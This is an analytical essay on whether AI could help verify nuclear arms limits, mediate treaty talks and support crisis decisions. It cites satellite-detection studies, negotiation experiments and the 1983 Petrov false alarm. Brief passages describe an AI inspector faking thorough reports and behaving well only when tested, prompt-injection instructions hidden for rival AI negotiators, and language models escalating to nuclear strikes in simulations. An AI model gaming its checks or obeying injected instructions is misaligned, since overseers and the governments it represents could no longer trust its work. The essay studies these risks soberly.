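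A satellite image cannot show which of a missile's re-entry vehicles contain nuclear warheads and which are decoys. It can show only the maximum number of warheads, such as four for a missile with four re-entry vehicles. That is enough to check a limit on deployed warheads, because counting a decoy as a warhead only brings the state closer to its limit. It would be useless for verifying disarmament, because a state could destroy four decoys and keep the warheads.

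To monitor storage sites, inspectors would first visit those a state had declared empty, and satellites would then watch them for new construction. At sites that hold warheads, the state would agree to give notice before moving large vehicles in or out. Radar satellites can detect ground shifts of millimetres between passes, so the state might cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay heavy chains across them, and AI would flag any disturbance. Morić and Korda concede that a state could still move a few weapons unseen.

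Remote checks would make up for some of their weaknesses by being more frequent. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors examine missiles at random. Ten checks a year would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of exposing at least one violation, and fifty would have a more than 99% chance. If the state cheated on only 2% of its missiles, fifty checks would detect the cheating about 64% of the time. On-site inspections also had gaps. Under New START, a base had an hour after the announcement of an inspection before it had to lock down, which was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away.

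There is some evidence that remote monitoring works. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on any large scale. But American analysts could draw on more than a decade of data exchanges and inspections, which they would not have for China.

Trained analysts could do most of what AI does in this scheme if they had more time. The scheme depends mainly on the satellites and on the inspected state's willingness to open its silo doors. People who want remote verification therefore have little reason to wait for advanced AI or to speed up its development.

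### How well does AI read the images?

The most informative test was a search for anti-aircraft missile sites. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 101 sites in China, then used it to search about 90,000 square kilometres elsewhere in the country's south-east, an area the size of Portugal that contained 16 known sites. The network was right more than 99% of the time on test images from the training set. In the search, it found all 16 sites but also wrongly flagged 338 other places.

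The drop occurs because missile sites are rare. The software cuts the landscape into millions of small overlapping tiles, almost none of which contain a site, so even a tiny error rate produces many errors. Cannaday and colleagues calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 mistakes in just 10,000 square kilometres.

They then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combined the results.

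| Method | Known sites found, out of 16 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| Best combination that missed no known site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| Combination with the best overall score | 15 | 11 | 58% |

These figures probably overstate performance slightly, because the team tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on the same 16 sites. Finding every known site also doesn't show that the method would find unknown ones, and two of the 16 were found only through an earlier AI search. Still, the practical gain is large. In that earlier search, people checked about 2,100 candidate locations in 42 minutes, 81 times faster than scanning the whole area by eye.

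Look-alikes are another source of error. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a detector for passenger and cargo planes reached 96% accuracy, and 92% of the objects it marked as planes were planes. For excavators, the figures were 89% and 81%, because the software often mistook road graders for excavators. Adding graders to the training data as a separate category raised the figures to 95% and 91%. This is encouraging for look-alikes that are known beforehand, but a government hiding missile launchers would try to invent new ones.

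Both experiments are old for AI research, and current models would very likely make fewer mistakes per image. But when the targets are rare, even a low error rate could still produce more false alarms than real detections.

Inspection agencies already use AI on other kinds of data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the body that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining seismic readings with underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, where automated video analysis can flag anomalies. But promising algorithms can sit unused for years while officials validate them and governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

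### From weak signs to strong evidence

Suppose AI reviews images of 1,000 sites once a week and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of reviews. In 52,000 reviews a year, it would raise about 52 false alarms. If there is also one real violation a year, and the system has a 90% chance of spotting it, only about 1.7% of alarms (0.9 of 52.9) would be real, so a government that accused its rival of cheating after each alarm would nearly always be wrong.

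More evidence changes this quickly. Suppose there are three further signs to look for: a crane beside the silo, extra guards on the road and a missing notification. Each one accompanies half of all real violations but only 5% of false alarms. Seeing one therefore makes a violation ten times more likely relative to an innocent explanation. In terms of odds,

odds after the sign = odds before × (0.5 / 0.05).

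With the alarm alone, the odds of a violation are about 0.017 to 1. One sign raises the probability to about 15%, two to 63%, and three to 95%. No single sign would persuade anybody, but the alarm and all three signs together make a strong case. A missing sign lowers the odds. They fall by nearly half if no crane appears, for example.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that in innocent cases one does not make another more likely. Ordinary maintenance may bring both the crane and the guards, in which case seeing the guards adds almost no evidence once analysts have seen the crane. A cheating state would exploit this by describing warhead loading as maintenance. Morić and Korda propose watching for longer, because a base that needs maintenance three times as often as its neighbours starts to look suspicious. Advanced AI might help a good deal, since it could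 compare years of images, notifications and shipping records from every base at once and look for innocent explanations too.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

Satellites cannot inspect a state's internal warhead records, such as maintenance logs. A government could prove how many warheads it has in storage by opening its custody records, production accounts and transport orders, but this would give a rival some of its most valuable secrets. A confidential AI inspector is meant to avoid this problem. It would examine the secret data, report only the agreed conclusions and then be deleted along with the data.

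The research organisation Forethought outlined such a system in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Two parties jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then writes a report for both parties with its conclusions, including whether it had proper access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operators delete the data from its servers. With nuclear secrets, it would be safer to erase the auditor too, since it might retain some of what it read. In a nuclear audit, a question might be whether the state has more than 3,000 warheads in total, and the answer could be yes, no or unclear.

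Forethought did not design this specifically for warheads. It considers the idea technically difficult because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable, and it suggests legal and financial audits as early uses.

Both governments would have to trust the machine. The host would fear that it contained a hidden transmitter, and the other side would fear that the host had tampered with it to produce a favorable result. Arms-control experts have struggled with this problem for decades, even with much simpler equipment. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how a detector could confirm that plutonium came from weapons without revealing secret details, but the project lost political support before they resolved how to authenticate the equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still calls authentication an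 open problem in arms control.

AI makes the problem worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the physical measurements used in past treaties, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Methods for examining the inner workings of a neural network cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Forethought suggests first finding out whether one can demonstrate exactly what code is running on a computer in a room with both parties.

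The AI inspector would also need complete data. If it has records for only half the warheads, it will get the total wrong, however capable it is. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, it let the IAEA go anywhere at any time to reconstruct what the programme had produced. AI could make that kind of reconstruction much faster. But South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, whereas a state that still relies on thousands of warheads has good reason to refuse such access.

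A host could forge records as well as withhold them, and AI makes forgery easier. Forethought accepts that checking an institution that is actively manipulating its data is substantially harder than checking an honest one, and proposes building prototypes designed to detect whether they are in a counterfeit environment. The best protection is probably to check the records against evidence the host cannot easily change, such as another country's old satellite images, numbered seals, or radiation readings from warheads chosen by inspectors. The forger would then have to make decades of documents consistent with all of that evidence.

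Even very short answers can leak sensitive information. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one location from 1,000, because ten answers can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. Negotiators would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how many the inspector may answer over the life of the treaty.

Zero-knowledge protocols may be better than AI for checking whether an object is a real warhead. These procedures, sometimes built into physical equipment, prove one statement while revealing nothing else. Mayhew and colleagues consider them promising. They are complicated and unfamiliar to negotiators, but the proof does not depend on an AI system behaving as intended. AI would be more useful for judging whether a whole set of records is consistent. That task requires something close to advanced AI, although trusted hardware and access to the records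 may well be scarcer than capable AI.

### Ways the checking could fail

AI learns from examples, and there are hardly any examples of states cheating on nuclear limits, such as by secretly loading extra warheads. Cannaday and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by training on the parts of a site, since their 101 sites contained thousands of launch pads and launch vehicles. Governments could also stage mock violations to provide examples. Another option is to train the software on ordinary activity at a base and have it flag departures, which requires no examples of cheating. The drawback is that ordinary activity changes, because modernisation keeps bringing new construction and unfamiliar vehicles to the bases.

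A more basic worry is that a state could keep a secret stockpile at a site nobody monitors. Morić and Korda reply that hidden warheads have military value only in significant numbers, and that storing many of them safely takes bunkers, several rings of fencing and sheltered loading areas, all visible from space. Commercial satellite images have already revealed work on nuclear storage sites in Belarus and the United States. I would add that this reply depends on the size of the permitted arsenals. Twenty hidden warheads would hardly matter if two states had 4,000 each, but they would matter a great deal if each had agreed to keep 100, and after complete disarmament even one or two could be decisive. Remote monitoring is therefore much better suited to capping today's arsenals than to abolishing them.

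Concealment may also improve faster than detection. Allison and Herzog study this for states trying to build their first bomb in secret. They subtract an index of detection ability, D, from an index of the ability to hide, P, starting D at 50 and P at 20. In their model, AI raises P along a smooth, steep curve, while D rises in occasional jumps, usually after a scandal. To use invented rates, if P doubled every three years and D made one jump to 60, P would overtake D in just under five years. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way of thinking, not a forecast, and states would still need fissile material even with AI. The faster remedy may be administrative, since inspectorates could start using existing detection software sooner.

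An AI inspector may also learn to write thorough-looking reports without doing the checks if developers reward it for how thorough its reports look. Governments could plant known discrepancies in the records to see whether it finds them, run several inspectors built by different countries, and have people recheck a sample of the work. These measures would not fully protect them from a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. It is safest to use AI to suggest where human inspectors should look, and to settle any serious accusation with a physical measurement.

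Some governments will object that monitoring helps enemies target their weapons, and Mayhew and colleagues acknowledge that detailed, current data can do so. The risk is small for silos, which cannot move and are already mapped by rivals. It is serious for mobile launchers, which depend on hiding to survive, and for a country like China that has relied on secrecy to protect a smaller force. Morić and Korda would limit the exposure by letting launchers go without markings on patrol and by keeping inspection windows short. Better sensing could still help a state plan a first strike, with or without a treaty.

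Better AI analysis could make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this could happen with limits on AI training. As AI gets better at drawing conclusions from scraps of data, the inspected state releases less for fear of spying. The other side is then less sure of compliance and demands more access, which deepens that fear. Daley proposes letting the inspected state audit what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and testing beforehand how much repeated questions reveal. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

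Technology also cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. AI could reduce the doubt, but politicians who oppose a treaty can always point to whatever doubt remains.

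### Watching states and watching everyone

A far more drastic form of AI monitoring would cover whole populations. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what might follow if a new technology allowed small groups, or even individuals, to cause mass destruction. In one thought experiment, he imagined that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from easily available materials. Preventing every attack might then require constant surveillance of everyone, and he described a device that each person would wear, with AI analysing the video and sound. He recognised that a tyrant could also use such surveillance.

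Nuclear weapons are hard enough to make that checking limits on them doesn't require monitoring everyone. Monitors can concentrate on bases, factories and storage sites, and a government that signs a treaty consents to the monitoring and gets to monitor its rival in return. Monitoring sites would also produce far fewer false alarms. At a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.1%, monitoring 1,000 sites would produce about one false alarm a week, or 52 a year, while monitoring eight billion people would produce about eight million a week.

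The two could overlap if inspections collected information about individuals. Forethought imagines that robot inspectors might one day visit offices and interview employees, and a warhead's custody records include the names of the people who guard it. A treaty could limit the inspector to records about weapons and materials, and forbid it to report anything about individual workers to either government.

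## Could AI help rival governments reach nuclear agreements?

Inspections are of little use until governments agree on limits to verify, and the United States, Russia and China currently have no such agreement. AI might also help them reach one by finding bargains that human negotiators miss. How much it could help depends on why negotiators miss those bargains.

### Why rivals miss good bargains

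In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find a peaceful settlement. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement they would both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whether it wins or loses. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side on average (half of 100, minus 20), so any peaceful division that gives both more than 30 is better for both. An arms race raises a similar question, because it costs both sides a great deal and may leave neither safer.

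One reason rival governments fail to reach agreements is private information. Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that their rivals don't, and they can often get better terms by exaggerating. Talking doesn't fix this, since a government that is bluffing will make the same statements as one that isn't.

Another obstacle to agreement is that promises may not hold. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding more once it is strong enough.

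Fearon also considered whether states fight because some goods are hard to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He found this explanation the least convincing, because governments can usually add a payment, bring in another issue or take turns. Where they can't, he thought the obstacle usually lay in domestic politics and similar causes. Powell (2006) argued that the problem with indivisible goods is that states can't rely on each other's promises. Two states could draw lots for something they cannot share, but this would work only if the loser accepted the result.

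An AI negotiator can help least when governments don't trust each other to keep their promises. Better monitoring makes some promises safer to accept, because a government that detects cheating early has time to respond. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce parts of a treaty, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to give a machine the power to punish it. And monitoring cannot reveal what a government will want years later. AI could also make matters worse. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account of war to the race for advanced AI and argues that it carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because rivals cannot trust each other's promises.

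AI has better prospects of helping when negotiators run out of time, an obstacle that Fearon's rational leaders don't face. Forethought points out that real negotiators often miss the best available deal when time is short, many parties are involved or they cannot exchange information openly. Nuclear talks usually have at least two of these problems.

### A bargain that works only as a package

Suppose State A has a large arsenal and a missile-defence system, while State B has a smaller arsenal and relies on secrecy to protect it. They are discussing three measures. The invented figures below show how much each state would gain or lose from each.

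| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| A limits its missile defences | −6 | +8 |
| B caps its warheads | +4 | −3 |
| B admits inspectors | +4 | −3 |
| All three together | +2 | +2 |

Each measure on its own leaves one state worse off, so that state refuses it, and the same is true of any pair of measures. For example, if A limits its defences in return for a warhead cap without inspections, A still loses 2 points. Only the full package benefits both states, so diplomats who took the issues one at a time, or left inspections for a later round, would reach no agreement.

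Three measures can form only seven packages, which anybody can check by hand, but twenty can form more than a million, and real treaty provisions also come in many versions. Software can search all of these packages quickly, but only if it has data on how much each government values each measure, and governments have good reasons to hide that.

### Delegates and a neutral mediator

Forethought, which also outlined the confidential AI inspector, has sketched a system meant to get around this. Each government has its own AI delegate, which reads background documents and questions officials until it has a working model of what they want. It consults them again when it cannot judge something important. The delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which can hear private information from both without passing it on. The mediator looks for deals that both sides would like and sends each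 government a proposal, along with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why it would be difficult to get more.

In the example, B could tell the mediator that it would admit inspectors in return for limits on A's defences. B might never tell A this, because A could treat the inspections as already conceded and start bargaining from there. But if the mediator proposes a package that includes inspections, A can guess that B would accept them, even if the talks then collapse.

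The mediator could belong to a trusted third party. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that everyone can examine, but concedes that the security needed for such uses isn't possible today. It also considers getting an AI delegate to serve the real interests of the party it represents, rather than just say what that party wants to hear, an unsolved problem. It recommends practising on small matters such as the office thermostat, and expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

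### The deals no mediator can guarantee

Better engineering would not remove a limit that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who cannot be sure in advance that a sale would benefit them both. Because each has a reason to misstate that value, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale unless it sometimes forces one party to accept a loss or an outsider contributes money.

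Suppose government A could cancel a missile-defence site in exchange for trade concessions from government B. Cancelling it would cost A the equivalent of $4 billion, and B would give concessions worth up to $6 billion. Each knows only that the other's figure is between zero and $10 billion, with every amount equally likely. A mediator asks both for their figures and splits the difference. If both are honest, the price is $5 billion and each gains $1 billion. But A can get a better price by overstating its cost, and B by understating what it would give. If each misstates its figure by the amount that gives it the best average result, A asks for about $5.2 billion, B offers about $4.8 billion, and the mediator finds no deal.

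On these assumptions, no mediator can do better on average than this one. It produces a deal only when the site is worth at least $2.5 billion more to B than to A, so it misses 44% of the worthwhile deals. But those are the least valuable ones, and the mediator still achieves 84% of the total possible gain. A superintelligent mediator would face the same limit, because the limit comes from the parties' incentives.

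The same thing can happen to a package. If each state in the earlier example overstated its losses by 3 points, the full package would appear to leave each 1 point worse off, and the mediator would report that there was nothing to agree on.

The problem is easier to solve when both sides already know that a deal is well worth making, because the mediator can then propose a fixed price. Had everyone known that the site was worth less than $4.5 billion to A and more than $5.5 billion to B, for example, the mediator could have proposed $5 billion. The theorem also assumes that the mediator cannot check what the two sides tell it. A confidential AI inspector might confirm how many warheads a state has or what a missile-defence site costs to run, which would leave less room for bluffing. It could not look up how much a president would give up to keep the site, because that figure is not recorded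 anywhere. AI could therefore help more with private information about weapons than with private information about resolve.

Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. It aims for a system in which lying rarely helps much, or in which the parties find it hard to tell when lying would help.

### The Habermas Machine

The largest experiment on AI mediation dealt with ordinary political disagreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

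Participants worked in groups, usually of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes to select the leading statements, which participants then ranked themselves. They also wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised versions for another vote.

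To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators were not professionals, but they earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

The discussions also brought people closer together. Agreement, measured as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. A virtual citizens' assembly with 200 demographically representative participants produced similar results, although views on Brexit did not change.

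It is less clear that the AI itself was responsible, because views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The effect may come from hearing each person privately and then offering the group a common text, in which case the AI's main advantage is that it can do this in seconds.

That procedure resembles some diplomacy. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators carried successive drafts of a single text between the Egyptian and Israeli delegations. But the British participants risked nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, and they had little reason to lie about their opinions. Tessler and colleagues say that using the system fairly requires good faith. The procedure also selected the statement by vote, whereas any government can veto a treaty.

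A system that proposes package deals would also need information that the Habermas Machine does not use. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the machine, explains that a mediator which counts how strongly people feel may reward those who overstate their feelings. The machine avoids this by using only rankings. A package deal, though, depends on how strongly each side wants each part. In the earlier example, if limits on A's missile defences were worth 5 points to B instead of 8, they would still be B's top priority, but the full package would leave B worse off. The experiment is good evidence that AI can write text that people who disagree will accept, but weak evidence about bargaining between armed rivals.

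### Experiments with something to win or lose

Hale and Gratch (2026) came closer to real bargaining in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They ran 164 disputes over an online order for a basketball jersey. A person played the seller and could earn a bonus for a good deal, while an AI played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

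The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It also reduced the sellers' anger and other negative emotions, while the human mediators did not significantly reduce them. In disputes where the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to produce more total value than the human mediators, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. With so few disputes, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

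The mediators in this study could see how much each side valued each issue. A nuclear mediator would probably have to get this information from governments that were trying to mislead it. Arms-control talks most need help avoiding breakdowns, and the AI did not clearly prevent them even with this information.

An AI delegate could also make its own side more stubborn. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking to either an AI or a professional mediator. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted had an average error about a third smaller than the professionals'. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed the student's views in some way, nearly twice the professionals' rate. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked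 to a professional rated them as less important. The groups were small, and the experiment measured how prepared people felt, not what they went on to agree. Bergen and Kraus later cut the affirmation rate to 16.8% by rewriting the AI's instructions, though a foreign ministry might well prefer the more affirming version.

Some familiar rules of negotiation still apply when AI systems represent both sides. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times. Negotiators instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often but got less from the deals they made, while dominant negotiators got more. A government that chose its AI delegate for toughness might therefore get better terms when talks succeeded, but more of its talks might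 fail.

Some entrants also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in their messages for the other side's AI to follow. In a nuclear negotiation, a government could use this technique to take control of another government's AI negotiator.

Differences in quality between the delegates could be a more lasting problem. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic had versions of its Claude model buy and sell belongings for its staff. It ran four versions of the market at once, two of which mixed a stronger model with a weaker one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were sizeable, since the 186 deals totaled a little over $4,000, or about $22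 each on average. The people with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse.

Governments would certainly worry that a rival had a better model, and a state that suspected this would have reason to refuse automated talks altogether or to insist that both delegates run on the same model. All these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, and current systems would probably draft and search better. But more capable models would not remove the incentive to mislead, and they could widen the gap between a state that has them and one that doesn't.

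### When a government does not want the deal

A more basic objection is that negotiators may already understand the available deals and reject them. China, for example, refuses to discuss limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Khaleej Times' *China says Xi-Putin-Trump meeting in Shenzhen will promote global peace, stability* (2026) reports China's position that the two largest nuclear powers should talk to each other first. Beijing can also see without AI that its growing arsenal should give it a stronger bargaining position in a few years.

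The Polish defence site Portal Obronny takes the objection further in *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, tracing China's secrecy to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A fairly small force can back up that promise only if it survives an attack. On this view, China's resistance follows from its doctrine, and no offer would remove it.

Washington has a similar problem. According to Donald Trump, China would stop its buildup in return for the 2,000-weapon cut it requested before the Shenzhen summit. The Arms Control Association reports that he then said a country needs only about ten weapons, but that such a reduction would be hard for him to make. He seems to have understood the offer and even doubted the military need for most of the arsenal. Politics probably held him back, and Fearon expected politics to be the cause when an issue looks impossible to divide.

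But a government that refuses one set of terms may accept another. Trump's account, if it is accurate, suggests that China would agree to a deal on some terms. Portal Obronny counts about 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile, 4,400 in the Russian one and 600 in China's. Removing 2,000 would leave the United States with 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China but well under half of Russia's total. No American president is likely to accept that unless Russia cuts too, so the two-country deal Trump described might make sense only if Russia joined it.

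A mediator could work on problems like this, such as whether retired American warheads would count towards the 2,000. The gap between the stockpile figure and SIPRI's total of 5,042 suggests there are about 1,300 of these. China might reply that warheads out of service do not threaten it. Another possibility is a ceiling that allows China some growth and binds all three countries later.

The argument from doctrine is also weaker than it looks. Secrecy is valuable to China largely because its force is small compared with what the United States could destroy in a first strike or shoot down afterwards. Portal Obronny itself lists an end to American missile defence among China's conditions. If Washington accepted limits on its defences, China would lose less by being open about its weapons. In the earlier example, B lost 3 points by admitting inspectors. If limits on A's defences reduced that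 loss to 1, B would gain 4 points from the package instead of 2.

This reply convinces me that acceptable packages may exist, but it doesn't show that governments would choose them. Limits on missile defence would mean cutting back Golden Dome, which has powerful supporters in the United States, and China would need confidence that a later president would not restart it. An AI delegate would not overrule a leader who preferred to avoid a fight with those supporters. Forethought would train delegates to get results that the principal would consider good, and a leader may put the next election ahead of a safer world. AI could do the most good where officials already want an agreement but cannot find one that all sides would accept.

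### Secret deals among the few

Tools that help enemies cooperate would also help conspirators. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings and coups, and worries that AI companies could use such tools to collude against everyone else. Currently, a plotter has to reveal the plan to a potential recruit before knowing whether that person will join it or report it. A confidential mediator could remove that danger by telling two people about each other only if both were willing to take part. In a nuclear-armed state, officers could use such a mediator to organise a plot to seize power and the weapons.

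Two or three large powers could also collude on a deal that suits them because the burden falls on an absent country. Portal Obronny has already warned that a badly designed agreement among Washington, Moscow and Beijing could weaken the American promise to protect Poland and other European allies, which have no seat at the talks. An AI mediator that looks only for deals the participants like would not treat this as a flaw. Forethought separately warns that a state could use tools that make commitments binding to make an extortionate threat believable.

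Some precautions for arms control are fairly simple. Governments could restrict the mediator to accredited delegations, have it consider the interests of affected allies, and publish every agreement in full. They could also keep a sealed record of the talks for a court or legislature to open if it suspected abuse. But officials who expected somebody to read that record might tell the mediator less, and it would find fewer deals. Forethought expects the benefits of carefully chosen versions of these tools to outweigh the harms, partly because somebody will probably build them anyway, though it regards the question as open. Tools that work in public, such as one for drafting a treaty text in the open, carry much less risk of abuse and would be a sensible place to start.

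## Could AI help leaders avoid nuclear use in a crisis?

Even a good treaty would leave thousands of warheads in place, and leaders would still have to get through crises without using them. Their decisions will depend heavily on what they believe is happening, and AI could make those beliefs more or less accurate. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI was already integral to the command's mission, as Kimball noted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

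### From the sensor to the leader

A missile alarm usually begins with a satellite that detects the heat of a rocket engine. Ground radars can confirm it only several minutes later, once the missile has risen above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the reports and decide how far to trust them. If they take the alarm seriously, senior commanders brief the head of government and present possible responses. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time available at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut it to under ten minutes because they get much closer before anyone detects them.

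AI at the warning centre could compare satellite, radar and other data faster than people can, and flag signals that resemble known faults. But it could also merge conflicting reports into a single picture that hides the conflict. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that this kind of merging may give leaders false confidence.

At the briefing, AI could suggest responses that the commanders had overlooked, or question an assumption that everyone in the room shares. But leaders under stress may trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. Kimball also worries about software that draws up the list of military responses. A leader with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option that the software left out.

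AI could also help rivals communicate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Software can now translate such a message in seconds and flag phrases that could be read as either mild or threatening. An unflagged mistranslation could be disastrous, so each government would still want its own linguists to check the text. Each could also send its original wording alongside the translation.

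Speed is not always an advantage, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one of whom argued that diplomacy through human channels can calm a crisis by slowing everyone down. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials proposed many of their most dangerous ideas in the first days and then had time to reject them. If AI cuts the analysis of an alarm from eight minutes to two, the leader gains six minutes to think, unless commanders start asking for a decision six minutes sooner.

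### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were terrible. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

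Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later said he had thought the odds were about even.

He had several reasons for doubt. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made little sense. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The specialists watching the satellite's images could not see any missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches, although it could not have detected missiles that early. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

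Petrov kept a false warning of an attack from reaching his superiors and the Soviet leadership as a real one. He is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but no one can know whether he did, because they would still have had to believe the warning and choose to act on it.

### What an AI adviser would have needed to know

An AI adviser could have weighed the evidence with a simple calculation, but the answer would have depended on the numbers people gave it. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites would certainly have detected one. Suppose also that the system produced a false alarm once in every 1,000 nights. Then

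odds of a real attack = 0.00001 / 0.001 = 0.01,

or a probability of about 1%. The small number of missiles lowers this further. If 2% of real attacks but half of all false alarms would involve so few, the odds fall by a factor of 25, and the probability of an attack is about 0.04%.

If the designers had assured everyone that false alarms would occur only once in a million nights, and the adviser had believed them, it would have put the chance of attack at 91% after the same alarm, or 29% after allowing for the number of missiles. The arithmetic is equally sound in both cases. Petrov knew something about the system that its reliability rating left out, so an adviser that received only the rating would have been less able to judge the alarm than he was.

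How likely an attack was before the alarm matters just as much. In a severe crisis, the chance might be 1 in 1,000 on a given night instead of 1 in 100,000. With the true false-alarm rate, the probability that the alarm is real would then be about 4%, which is high enough to frighten a head of government. Estimating the likelihood before the alarm takes a political judgement about the rival's intentions, and AI has no large set of past nuclear attacks to learn from.

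Training an adviser to reason exactly as Petrov did would also be a mistake. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system and filled the screens with a full-scale Soviet attack. Anyone who relied on the number of missiles would have concluded that it was real. Officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, which showed nothing unusual. Separate evidence helped in both 1979 and 1983, and collecting it does not require advanced AI. The Soviet Union later guarded against false alarms from sunlight by checking its satellites against another one in a different orbit.

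AI might have been most useful months before the alarm. It could have simulated what the satellites would see over a year and identified the nights when sunlight would reach the sensors at a misleading angle. Engineers could then have corrected the fault without time pressure. The Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance and searching for software vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses that governments should prioritise. This kind of testing would also fit the failsafe reviews that nuclear experts favoured in the 2024 survey.

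### AI in simulated crises

In most published experiments, AI has played the leader or a role close to it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now very old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day, and chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some form. They tended to build up their forces against each other, sometimes escalated suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

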